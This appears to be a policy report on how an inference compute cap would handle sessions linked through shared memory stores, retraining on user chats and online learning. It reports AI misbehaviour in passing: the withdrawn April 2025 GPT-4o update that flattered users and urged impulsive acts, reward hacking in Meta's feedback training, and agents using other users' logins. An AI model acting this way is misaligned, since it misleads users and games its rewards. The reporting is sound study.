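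How closely such agents are linked depends on when they read and write the account's memory. Suppose 10,000 agents read it when they start, and the software updates it only after they have all finished. During the run, the memory links the agents only as a common cause, as shared weights do. The next day's agents may depend on all 10,000, but if the memory is a 2,000-token summary, it has room for an average of only a fifth of a token from each agent and would have to omit most of what they found.

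If the agents can write to the memory while they work, an agent that finds a flaw in a bank's software can alert the other 9,999 within the same run. The agents then form a linked group, but it would reach the cap only with far more agents or a much larger and faster model.

Ordinary subscribers could not afford this. At Aguirre's price for B200 chips, enough of them to run at the cap would cost about $500 million, while the ChatGPT Pro plan with the highest included usage costs $500 a month. A large business that pays per token could buy far more usage, and its account might contain anything from a few thousand unrelated customer enquiries to a large group of agents working on one problem. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would have to know how many sessions were running at once and which of them could read what the others wrote.

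## Stores shared by many users

A shared store is a collection of records that several users' sessions can read and sometimes write. An AI office assistant might use the company handbook to answer questions, or keep notes on how it solved one employee's problem and use them to help another. Such a store can link the sessions of people who have never met. Unlike one person's chats, many people's sessions run at the same time, so their compute rates would add together if the store linked them.

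### How a record passes between sessions

A broadband company's AI agent might spend twenty minutes finding out that a customer's router has to stay unplugged for thirty seconds before it works again. The discovery can help the next customer only if the agent writes it down. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a memory service called Spark, in which each record has a title, the lesson and the question that a later agent would probably ask when it needed the lesson.

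Software then indexes the record. The simplest index lists which records contain each word. Many systems also convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "broadband box" can find a record about a router.

When another customer complains of a dead connection, the software searches the index for the records that most closely match the complaint. It should also discard any records the session has no permission to read. It then copies the best remaining matches into the session's context, as happens with user memory.

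In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) built a system like this for several agents that serve the same person. It adds at most ten records, or 2,000 tokens, to each model call. ChatGPT's first memory feature held about as much text, but a session in Lum and Zhang's system can make many calls and receive different records each time. Some systems search automatically, but in Spark the model decides when to search, so a record has no effect on a session in which the model never searches for it.

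The delay before other sessions can read a new memory is usually short. Lum and Zhang's software makes each search wait up to five seconds for earlier writes about the same user to finish. Without such a rule, agents may work from old information. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent updating a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. Even with a delay of several minutes, a long-running session could use what another had just discovered.

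### Read-only and writable stores

A handbook that sessions can read but not change is a common cause of their answers, as a model's weights are. If its page on holiday pay is outdated, two employees who ask about it may get the same wrong answer without their sessions affecting each other. Sessions could affect each other through the handbook only if they could edit it.

Sessions can communicate through a store that they can write to. Product descriptions often fail to distinguish such stores from those that sessions can only read. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide for developers, lists both a searchable collection of documents and a store shared by several agents as things people call memory. A regulator would need to ask which sessions can add to a collection and whether their additions reach other users.

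A store can also change from one kind to the other. In one experiment, Tablan and colleagues let agents fill a store with lessons, then froze it and gave other agents read-only access. The readers could not affect one another. They still depended on the sessions that had filled the store, but those sessions had finished and no longer used any compute. If a company updated its store once a month and froze it between updates, the store would carry information from last month's sessions to this month's without linking current sessions to one another.

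### What agents learn from earlier sessions

*Learning on the Job* tests how much a writable store can improve an agent whose weights never change. Its authors work for The Memory Company, which develops Spark. The benchmark has 97 banking tasks. In each one, the agent talks with a customer played by a second AI model, and it has to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to the bank's database. Software then checks the database.

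The agent, which ran on Mistral Large, attempted each of the 97 tasks four times and tried them all once before repeating any. In the baseline condition, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next, and it succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. In the other two conditions, it wrote a lesson in a store after each conversation. When it learned only whether it had passed or failed, its success rate rose to 10.3%, or 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct actions after each failure, the rate was 17.0%, or 2.6 times the baseline. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory, compared with five when it learned only whether it had passed or failed.

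It is less clear whether lessons from one customer helped another. The experiment used only simulated customers, one for each task, and each came back in every round. By the end of the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but they made little difference. The agent with corrections solved nine tasks in that round, the one with verdicts five, and the one without memory six. The agent with corrections improved when it met the same situations again, solving 18 tasks in the second round, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth.

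Tablan and colleagues suggest that lessons did not carry over between tasks because each task depends on its own rule. Real customers often share a problem, as with the faulty router, so a lesson from one could help thousands of others. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens. It also gives the agent perfectly reliable feedback, which a real company would rarely have.

The frozen stores give firmer evidence that a model can benefit from lessons recorded by another company's model. When Mistral Large read the store that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had built on the same tasks, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above what it achieved with its own lessons. Claude's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store. A rule that linked only the sessions of a single model would not cover this sharing between models.

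### Sharing experience but not preferences

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested sharing between users more directly. Their system, ShareMem, separates experience, or knowledge of how to do a task, from each user's preferences. For example, an agent might learn from a shared record to check where the user likes to sit before it books a flight, then find the answer, perhaps a window seat, in that user's own memory.

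In ShareMem, a model first condenses each user's sessions into general procedures, following instructions to replace personal details with placeholders. It then merges the changes into a pool that all users' agents can search. For each task, an agent receives up to five records, which may come from its own user's history or from the pool.

One test used recorded web pages and 20 simulated users. The researchers gave all the example tasks for a website to one user and the test tasks for that site to another, so that no user had experience of the sites they were tested on. Access to the shared pool raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the test with Qwen, the model that had gained most, and divided the tasks differently. Sharing added 1.3 points when users had their own experience of the relevant site for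 about half the tasks, but gave no benefit when they had it for nearly all of them.

A second test, with 56 simulated users and 771 tasks such as ordering deliveries and arranging travel, allows a comparison between a shared store and user memory. The shared pool started empty and grew as agents completed tasks. Qwen succeeded 7.0% of the time with no memory and 26.9% with its user's preferences. Adding the user's own experience made no difference, but adding other users' experience brought the rate to 29.1%. User memory therefore raised the success rate about nine times as much as the shared pool did. The result might differ for agents doing scientific research, where others' discoveries probably matter more than personal taste.

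The amount of text in a store is a poor guide to its effect. In three coding tests, ShareMem's pool ended up with 40, 17 and 1 records. A version that never merged or deleted records accumulated more than 460 each time and scored lower. An inference cap that excluded small stores could therefore miss some of the more useful ones.

### Unintended effects on other users

Information can also cross between users in ways that nobody wants. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three people who ask a hospital's AI agent how many patients it had "last year". The first means the calendar year and gets the right answer. The second explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent saves that definition. The third also means the calendar year, but the agent uses the saved definition and gives the wrong number.

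The researchers tested for such effects by running a later user's task with and without the earlier user's session in the store. This is essentially the noninterference test, applied to one session at a time. They wrote 34 instructions that made sense for one user but would mislead another, such as a rule for rounding costs, and paired each with up to three later tasks. The agent, running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, got all of these tasks right when the store did not contain the earlier session.

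They also tried having a model rewrite each record before it entered the store, to remove personal conventions while keeping the generally useful parts.

| Setting | Later runs affected | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital database eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well in the Slack workspace because the store contained only conversation, but the hospital records also included program code. The cleaning step might delete the sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding in the code, which a later session would then copy. Removing names and personal remarks from a company's shared records therefore does not necessarily make its users' sessions independent.

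The percentages show that a single earlier session can change a stranger's answer without either person knowing. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose instructions that would conflict with the later tasks. In the eICU tests, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers, which a user might easily believe. In the other 2%, the agent gave no answer.

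A record can reach a session and still have little effect. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 763 login records from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned at least one login belonging to somebody else. The agents rarely used other users' logins. One model used them in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note and 3 of 60 with another, and a second model used them in 0 of 30 runs.

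But when the researchers removed the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Restoring the right one cut this from 31 of 35 runs to one for the first model, and to none for the second. Hu and colleagues similarly found that useful experience had the largest effect on users who had none of their own. Two sessions with the same access to a store may therefore depend on it to very different degrees. A regulator would find far more links by counting every record that entered a context than by counting changes in what the agents did.

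### Keeping users apart in one store

The simplest way to keep one customer's records out of another's sessions in a shared database is to partition it, so that each customer's sessions search only that customer's section. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses MemLeak, a study by Priyanka Mudgal and colleagues of memory systems that serve many customers. In that study, one customer's information did not reach another when the system partitioned the store, filtered the search by owner, or checked who owned a record before releasing it.

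Access can also vary by record. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a single store in which each record lists the people who were present when the agent learned it. Software checks the list before the model receives anything, and if it cannot identify who is in the current conversation, it supplies only public records. The sessions linked by a record would then depend on its permissions rather than on the number of databases. A note from a three-person meeting could link those three people's sessions, while a public note could link everybody's.

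These protections depend on the software identifying the user correctly. While developing their system, Lum and Zhang found that using an agent's identifier instead of the user's mixed up people's information when several trials ran at once. In 450 trials of the finished system with every record marked private, no record reached an agent that should not have seen it. Other designs do worse, and *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people from one memory, found that methods based on search still leaked unauthorised or deleted information. Deciding what to protect is also difficult, because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) therefore plants personal facts in an agent's files and uses survey answers to decide which of them each simulated user would want to keep secret.

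Sometimes there is no partition between users. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), the agent program OpenClaw may put direct messages from different people into one main session unless its operator sets up stronger isolation. People sharing that session may not realize it. If a student tells a laboratory's agent about a medical appointment scheduled for Friday afternoon, the appointment may affect what the agent tells another student who wants to arrange a meeting.

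### Workplace memory in late 2026

Several companies now sell AI services that draw on the knowledge of a whole team or organisation. Google announced one, Workspace Intelligence, in April 2026. It searches an organisation's email, chats and files, along with outside services such as Salesforce. *Google's company memory is personal* (Reynar, 2026) points out that the Gemini Enterprise feature Google actually calls Memory builds a separate memory for each person. Teams can also create Projects, where members collect files and notes on a subject.

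Workspace Intelligence is a tool for finding documents, but sessions can affect one another through it. If one employee has Gemini draft a report and saves it, a colleague's session may find the report the next day. Under Aguirre's method, whether the first session's compute counts toward the second would depend on how much the employee changed the draft.

Tencent's Team Memory, which entered beta testing in August 2026, gives a team's agents shared access to chat history, code and documents. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, warns that a wrong fact in such a store causes problems for the whole team, where previously it would have inconvenienced one person.

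OpenAI followed in September with ChatGPT Spaces. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) describes it as a place for both projects and personal agents. Agents can share a workspace without sharing a memory, but a file that one agent edits and another reads would link them as a shared memory would.

Most workplaces are too small for a shared store to matter to an inference cap. A company with two million employees, each running one session of the hypothetical model used earlier, would reach a fifth of Aguirre's limit but twice the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. If each employee ran five agents at once, the company would reach Aguirre's limit too.

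A store shared by all the users of a popular consumer service could reach the cap much more easily. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not advertise a store that every user's sessions can write to. That is weak evidence that no such store exists, because users might not notice a collection of tips working in the background. The closest known example among consumer products is the lessons that Muse agents reportedly share with one another. Spark is designed to share what one agent learns with every agent connected to the same memory, regardless of who is using it, but it divides its records into isolated domains. The size of the linked group would therefore depend on how many agents use each domain.

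If a consumer service had such a store, each session would read only a tiny part of it. Under Lum and Zhang's limit of ten records, a session that searched once would learn directly from at most ten others, but each of those might have learned from ten more. If the sources never overlapped, seven steps would lead back to ten million sessions, enough to reach the cap if all were still running. In practice, many sessions would read the same popular records, and the effect of a lesson would usually fade as it passed between sessions.

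Spark's software combines groups of related records into new ones, so a single sentence in a new record could depend on thousands of sessions. Counting the records a session reads would then greatly understate the number of sessions that contributed to them.

### The open web as a shared store

Almost any model with a search tool can read what people have published as a result of earlier sessions. Someone might ask a chatbot to write a guide to fixing a router, then post the guide on a blog. A week later, a chatbot in another person's session might find the guide and repeat its advice. The first session would then have changed the answer given in the second, even though no company set up a shared store.

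The earlier definitions disagree about this case. Rushby's test treats text that a user pastes in as an input to the session, but a web page is harder to classify because the AI company's own search tool retrieves it. If the web counts as outside the machine, the page is an ordinary input; otherwise, the two sessions are not independent.

Under Aguirre's method, a blogger would break the chain of computation by rewriting the guide, but not by posting it unaltered. The page rarely shows which happened, and the AI company has no practical way to find out. Because Aguirre presumes a connection, nearly every session with web search would be linked to nearly every earlier session that might have produced something online, including sessions run by rival companies. The combined group would exceed the cap even if no single service came close. The rule would in effect ban web search for AI, and such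 a ban has little to do with how fast any one system can act.

The link through a human publisher is also weak in ways that matter for a speed limit, because publishing a page and getting it into search results take time, and few sessions will ever look for it. The session that wrote the router guide has almost certainly ended by the time anyone's session reads it.

If 10,000 agents can post online without human help, a developer can give them all the address of the same public page, where they can add discoveries and read one another's within seconds. The page would work like a private writable store, but the records would be on someone else's website, where the AI company might not log them. A cap that exempted everything on the public web would let developers easily link as many agents as they liked.

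Agents can share a store like this by accident, even in controlled tests. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined software for evaluating agents, which is supposed to keep separate attempts isolated. In the scoring stage of one coding benchmark, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. In WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, different runs may use the same sites and accounts. Information could therefore pass between runs, although the software limits which tasks can run at the same time. An online-shop test avoided the problem by creating fresh data for every attempt.

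The paper concludes that agents are separated only by what their tools and infrastructure prevent them from doing, whatever labels the researchers give to the runs. An AI company could apply this to the web by controlling what its agents can send. Inspect, a program for testing AI models, generates settings that turn off network access, but then the agent cannot search. A company could instead let sessions read public pages without posting to them, so that only people can carry text from a session to the web. Chatbots that can only search already work this way, but personal agents such as Muse can send messages themselves once the user approves.

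## Retraining on user conversations

A conversation can also affect other users' sessions by changing the model's weights, whereas user memory and shared stores only add text to a session's context. In periodic retraining, a company trains a new version of its model on conversations from weeks or months earlier. Those conversations help set the weights that produce replies for everyone who uses the new version. This links sessions across the whole service, but the process is slow and loses most of the detail.

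### From a chat to a new version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and September 2025. It tested the first seven internally and released the other eight to the public, a little more than a month apart on average.

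Each cycle starts with users' conversations with the deployed version. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then uses embeddings to find and drop messages that closely resemble others. A last step adjusts the mix so that, for example, at least 10% of the samples are the first exchange of a conversation and no single character accounts for more than 3%.

Annotators then read samples of these conversations, rank alternative replies and rewrite poor ones. Meta uses the rankings to train a reward model, a model that predicts which reply a person would prefer. Other models predict whether users will do things like send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. Meta tried five such signals, found them noisy and kept two, which it used only to help choose training examples.

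In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a real user's message, the reward model scores them, and the new version learns to imitate the best one. In reinforcement learning, the new version writes its own replies, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Meta evaluates the candidate versions and tests the best on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on Meta's measure of engagement depth.

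The effect of any one conversation on the retrained model is hard to trace. With rejection sampling, a user's message may enter the training set without the reply the user received. The message is then one of many that each shift the weights very slightly, and later sessions cannot look it up as they could a record in a shared store.

### Which conversations the companies use

The big AI companies generally train on consumers' conversations but not on business customers'. OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless users opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. It trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, a rule it has applied to outside developers' data since 1 March 2023. Anthropic began asking consumers for permission in August 2025, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing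 users until 8 October to choose. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* identifies Keep Activity as the relevant setting for consumers. As of October 2026, Google promised not to train its generative models on business customers' prompts without permission.

| Company | Trains on consumer chats? | Trains on business chats? | How long it keeps consumer chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the organisation opts in | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
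| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Separate commercial terms apply | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Only with the customer's permission | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off |

Meta gives its users less say. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train on the questions people in the European Union ask Meta AI, but the right to object that it mentions there covers public posts. In its summary of training data, Meta says it adds people's interactions with its AI features on a rolling basis, and it sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps them. The company told Fortune (2025) that retention follows its general privacy policy.

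Clicking a feedback button can override the usual settings. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. If a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off but sends feedback, Google may also collect the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Without feedback, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on temporary or incognito chats.

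Deleting a chat does not necessarily remove its influence on a model. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but models it has already trained on them remain unchanged. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception to the 30-day deletion limit for chats that the company has already separated from the user's account. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. If an Anthropic user does not delete a chat from 2026, the company could still use it to train a model in 2031.

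Opting out prevents a user's conversations from affecting later versions through training, but the user still gets replies from a model trained on other people's conversations. The same is true of a business whose data is never used for training, if its model was trained on consumers' conversations. A regulator therefore could not use a session's privacy setting to show that the session is independent of earlier ones.

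### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to users' ratings of replies.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and April 2025. For the April update, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable reply to a better one, so the signal favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

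The ratings together probably helped to change the model for everyone, including people who had never rated anything, though a single thumbs up would have made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues found links through shared stores by removing one earlier session and rerunning a later one. Applied to GPT-4o, this test of independence would probably have found nothing, because the effect would have appeared only when the researchers removed all the ratings together.

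The episode is weak evidence of how large the effect was, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the same update changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Meta researchers got a better controlled result by training a reward model to predict when a user would react to a reply with a heart. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), training against that reward model raised the number of these reactions by 28% in live tests. The training also led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers.

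OpenAI's checks did not stop the April update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Human review before release therefore did not prevent the ratings from affecting later users.

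### Learning from what users type next

Most users never click a rating button, but many complain in words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on those complaints without annotators or a reward model. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been yes or no only.

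The method runs the same model again with the objection added to its context, and checks how likely each token of the original reply would now be. For each token, it calculates

log (probability with the user's follow-up ÷ probability without it).

Suppose the model gave the token after "YES" a probability of 60% at first, but only 6% with the objection in its context. The token's score is the natural logarithm of 0.06 ÷ 0.6, or about −2.3. Because the score is negative, training makes that token less likely in similar situations; a positive score would make it more likely. If the user changes the subject instead of objecting, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing.

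Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. They compared a set chosen for its useful feedback with a random set of the same size. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

| Test | Before training | Chosen conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
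| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and the random conversations slightly worsened performance in maths and coding. But the conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so sessions with one company's models changed the behaviour of another's. This can happen whenever somebody publishes or sells conversations.

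The same method had a much stronger effect when the feedback was consistent. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model that learned from 50 exchanges beat the original model more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges it did so more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Thousands of users want different things, so much of what a shared model learns from them presumably cancels out. The researchers warn that their method cannot distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

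In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues examine which corrections should affect everyone. They split each user's comment into separate points and sort them into three kinds. A "Fix" is something that any good answer to the request would need, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy with cooking. A "Null" gives the model nothing reliable to learn about the original task, as when the user asks for an unrelated poem.

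The researchers freeze the original model and train two small add-on sets of weights. One learns the Fixes and changes how the model answers by default. The other learns from the Specs when to suggest a refinement, and otherwise leaves the first answer unchanged. Among real users' comments, only 18% to 19% of the points were Fixes, depending on which model sorted them. About 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls.

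On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reached 49.6. When Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model to follow both Fixes and Specs by default, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Developers therefore have their own reasons to stop one person's tastes from changing the model for everybody. Real feedback was fully usable in about half of the tasks, compared with 97% for feedback from simulated users.

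This four-fifths of user feedback can still affect other people, because the Specs also change weights that serve every user, although the second set changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on any test. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on one batch of tasks, used it on a second batch and trained it again on the new feedback. The model improved both times, so early conversations can influence several later versions.

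### Does a prompt break the chain?

Under Aguirre's method, a model's training total includes the AI computation used to produce its training data. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human apply this to a small model trained on a larger model's outputs. The small model's total also includes the computation used to train the larger one. Without such a rule, a developer could put most of the compute into one model and use its outputs to train another that stayed under the cap.

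The tracing stops at a significant change by a human, but Aguirre does not say how much change is significant. A conversation is hard to classify because a person wrote half of it and a model wrote the other half. The following results are worked out from his definitions.

If an ordinary prompt counts as a significant change, almost every link through users disappears. A user's message would be new human material, like a page of a novel, and nothing that led up to it would count. The replies are harder to exclude, because the model computes them after the user has written the prompt. A regulator could treat the whole conversation as the user's work, or count only the replies that go into training. Under the second option, with Meta's rejection sampling, the regulator would count the newly generated replies and any older ones that remain in the conversation's history.

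If an ordinary prompt does not count, the total includes all the past sessions that supplied the training set. These may still add little compute. Suppose a conversation with the hypothetical model used earlier involves processing 5,000 tokens, which takes 10^15 FLOP. A million such conversations would add 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the training cap.

But Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the result, which may include conversations that never reached the training set. When Meta's software removes near-duplicates, whether it keeps a message depends on what other people typed, so a discarded conversation could have changed which others were kept and therefore the model. Aguirre exempts discarded trial models only if developers discarded them based on human judgment, whereas Meta's software selects conversations automatically.

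On this reading, all of the service's inference compute counts toward the training cap. The hypothetical service runs at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and its model has already used 10^26 of the 10^27 FLOP that the cap allows. The remaining 9 × 10^26 FLOP would cover three million seconds of traffic, or about five weeks. A service this popular could never train on a longer period of its own traffic, even if it selected only a few conversations.

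If a company trains each new model from scratch on data that includes conversations with the previous one, the larger-model rule adds the training compute of all earlier models to the new model's total. If each training run used 10^26 FLOP, the tenth model would reach the cap, even though no single run had used more than a tenth of it. Continuing to fine-tune one model avoids this problem, because a regulator would count its original training only once.

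Both the strict and the lenient readings seem wrong. Under the strict one, a company's popularity counts against it, even though popularity has little to do with how capable its model is. Under the lenient one, the word "continue" counts as much as a page of careful instructions. A thumbs up adds a human judgment but doesn't change any text. An annotator who rewrites a bad reply clearly makes a significant change, and Google's reviewers do much the same when they suggest better responses.

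The weakness of the lenient reading is clearest with agents. A programmer might type ten words and leave an agent to work for eight hours, which takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, as much as 300 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's training permission covers coding sessions as well as chats. If the company trains a new model on the record of such a run, most of that data is an earlier model's work. This is close to the case that Aguirre's larger-model rule addresses, and a short human instruction at the start seems a poor reason to exempt it.

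A cut-off that fits the rule's purpose would depend on how much of the training material a person contributed. Ordinary chats mainly show a company what people want, so the rule would lose little by leaving out their compute. Long agent runs would count toward the cap. Even a million of the eight-hour runs would add only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap, but that share would grow with larger models and longer tasks. The company would need records of which messages came from people, and it could not always tell when a user had pasted in another AI's text.

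### The training cap or the inference cap

Whatever the cut-off, there is a good case for limiting slow retraining only through the training cap. If a round of retraining adds 10^24 FLOP to a model's total, this cancels out of the Inference Compute Rate, as the original training does, so a session still runs at 10^13 FLOP/s.

The purposes of the two caps also support the division. Retraining on conversations makes later models more capable, but it does not let current sessions work together. One agent's discovery cannot reach the others through the weights until the next version, and it may be filtered out before then. Dean and Larsen's proposal similarly counts customer sessions as part of a company's capabilities work if they feed into training.

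If slow retraining counted as a link between sessions under the inference cap, every session of a service that learns from its users would belong to the same linked group, and the service would break the cap once enough people used it.

The objection is that this division depends on the delay, which is not in Aguirre's formula. Training compute cancels only between two tokens from the same version of the model. If a company replaces the model in the middle of a session, the total for the next token includes the extra 10^24 FLOP. If that token comes a fiftieth of a second after the last one, the rate over that interval is 5 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or 500,000 times the cap.

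Averaging does not separate slow retraining from fast, even though 10^24 FLOP spread over a month is only 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, well under the cap. On the strict reading, in which all traffic counts, each update adds all the computation the service has done since the previous update. Over any long period, the average is therefore the service's full 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, three times the cap, whether updates are monthly or hourly.

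The regulator could instead treat each new version as the start of a new series of outputs. Retraining would then never count toward the inference rate, as the case for the training cap requires. But a company that released a new version every minute would get the same exemption, even though its agents might share discoveries through the weights nearly as fast as through a file of notes.

A workable division therefore needs a minimum delay in the rule itself, which could be chosen based on how long sessions last. Retraining on a session matters for a speed limit if the session is still running when a version trained on part of it enters service. With a month between versions, an hour-long chat will have ended long before then. A personal agent that works on one project all summer may still be running, so some of its early work could reach other agents before it finishes.

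The delay is also largely up to the company. Meta's cycle includes annotation, training and a week of live tests, while OpenAI took only about two days to release the April update once it was ready. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs no annotators, and its online form can adjust the weights after each user message. A company that automated the remaining checks could cut the delay from weeks to hours. Many ordinary agent sessions would then still be running when the model trained on them was deployed.

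## Updating a model within hours from its users

Online learning means updating a deployed model's weights from its current use, within hours or less. The coding tool Cursor has done this with two models, and its engineers have explained how. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November. The methods below predate the renaming.

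### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can suggest an edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

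Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to show nothing when a suggestion is likely to be wrong. In 2022, GitHub's rival tool Copilot added a small second model that scored suggestions using 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the Tab model itself.

In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

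0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so training encourages the model to show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10%. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

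The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they did not want.

Updating a model within hours from its users' reactions links their sessions quickly, but passes on little information from any one person. Each reaction gives the training process a yes or no about one suggestion, and the surrounding code. A programmer who discovers a flaw in a bank's software could tell other people's agents about it through a shared store, but would pass on almost nothing by pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

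### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the probability the model gives each possible action in each situation. For every suggestion that users saw, Cursor calculates which small change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely, then multiplies the change by the reward. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Averaged over many suggestions, these changes point in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

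The calculation is only correct if the suggestions came from the version that Cursor is about to change. Suppose an update stops Tab from proposing unnecessary comments, but the new version starts proposing new names for variables. Records from the old version show what users thought of the comments but contain few reactions to the names. Cursor has to release the new version to find out whether users like the names. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described the process.

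Each version therefore depends on the people who used the previous one. They reacted to suggestions that depended on still earlier users, so the dependence goes back to the start of the process. At that speed there could be 12 to 16 versions in a day. A programmer's choice at nine in the morning could influence what a stranger sees at noon, while both are still working. With monthly retraining, nearly all the sessions that supplied the data would have ended by the time the model was updated.

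### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but a simulation can copy a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can copy the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor added training on real use.

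In each cycle, Cursor first collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automated tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups of users.

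| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

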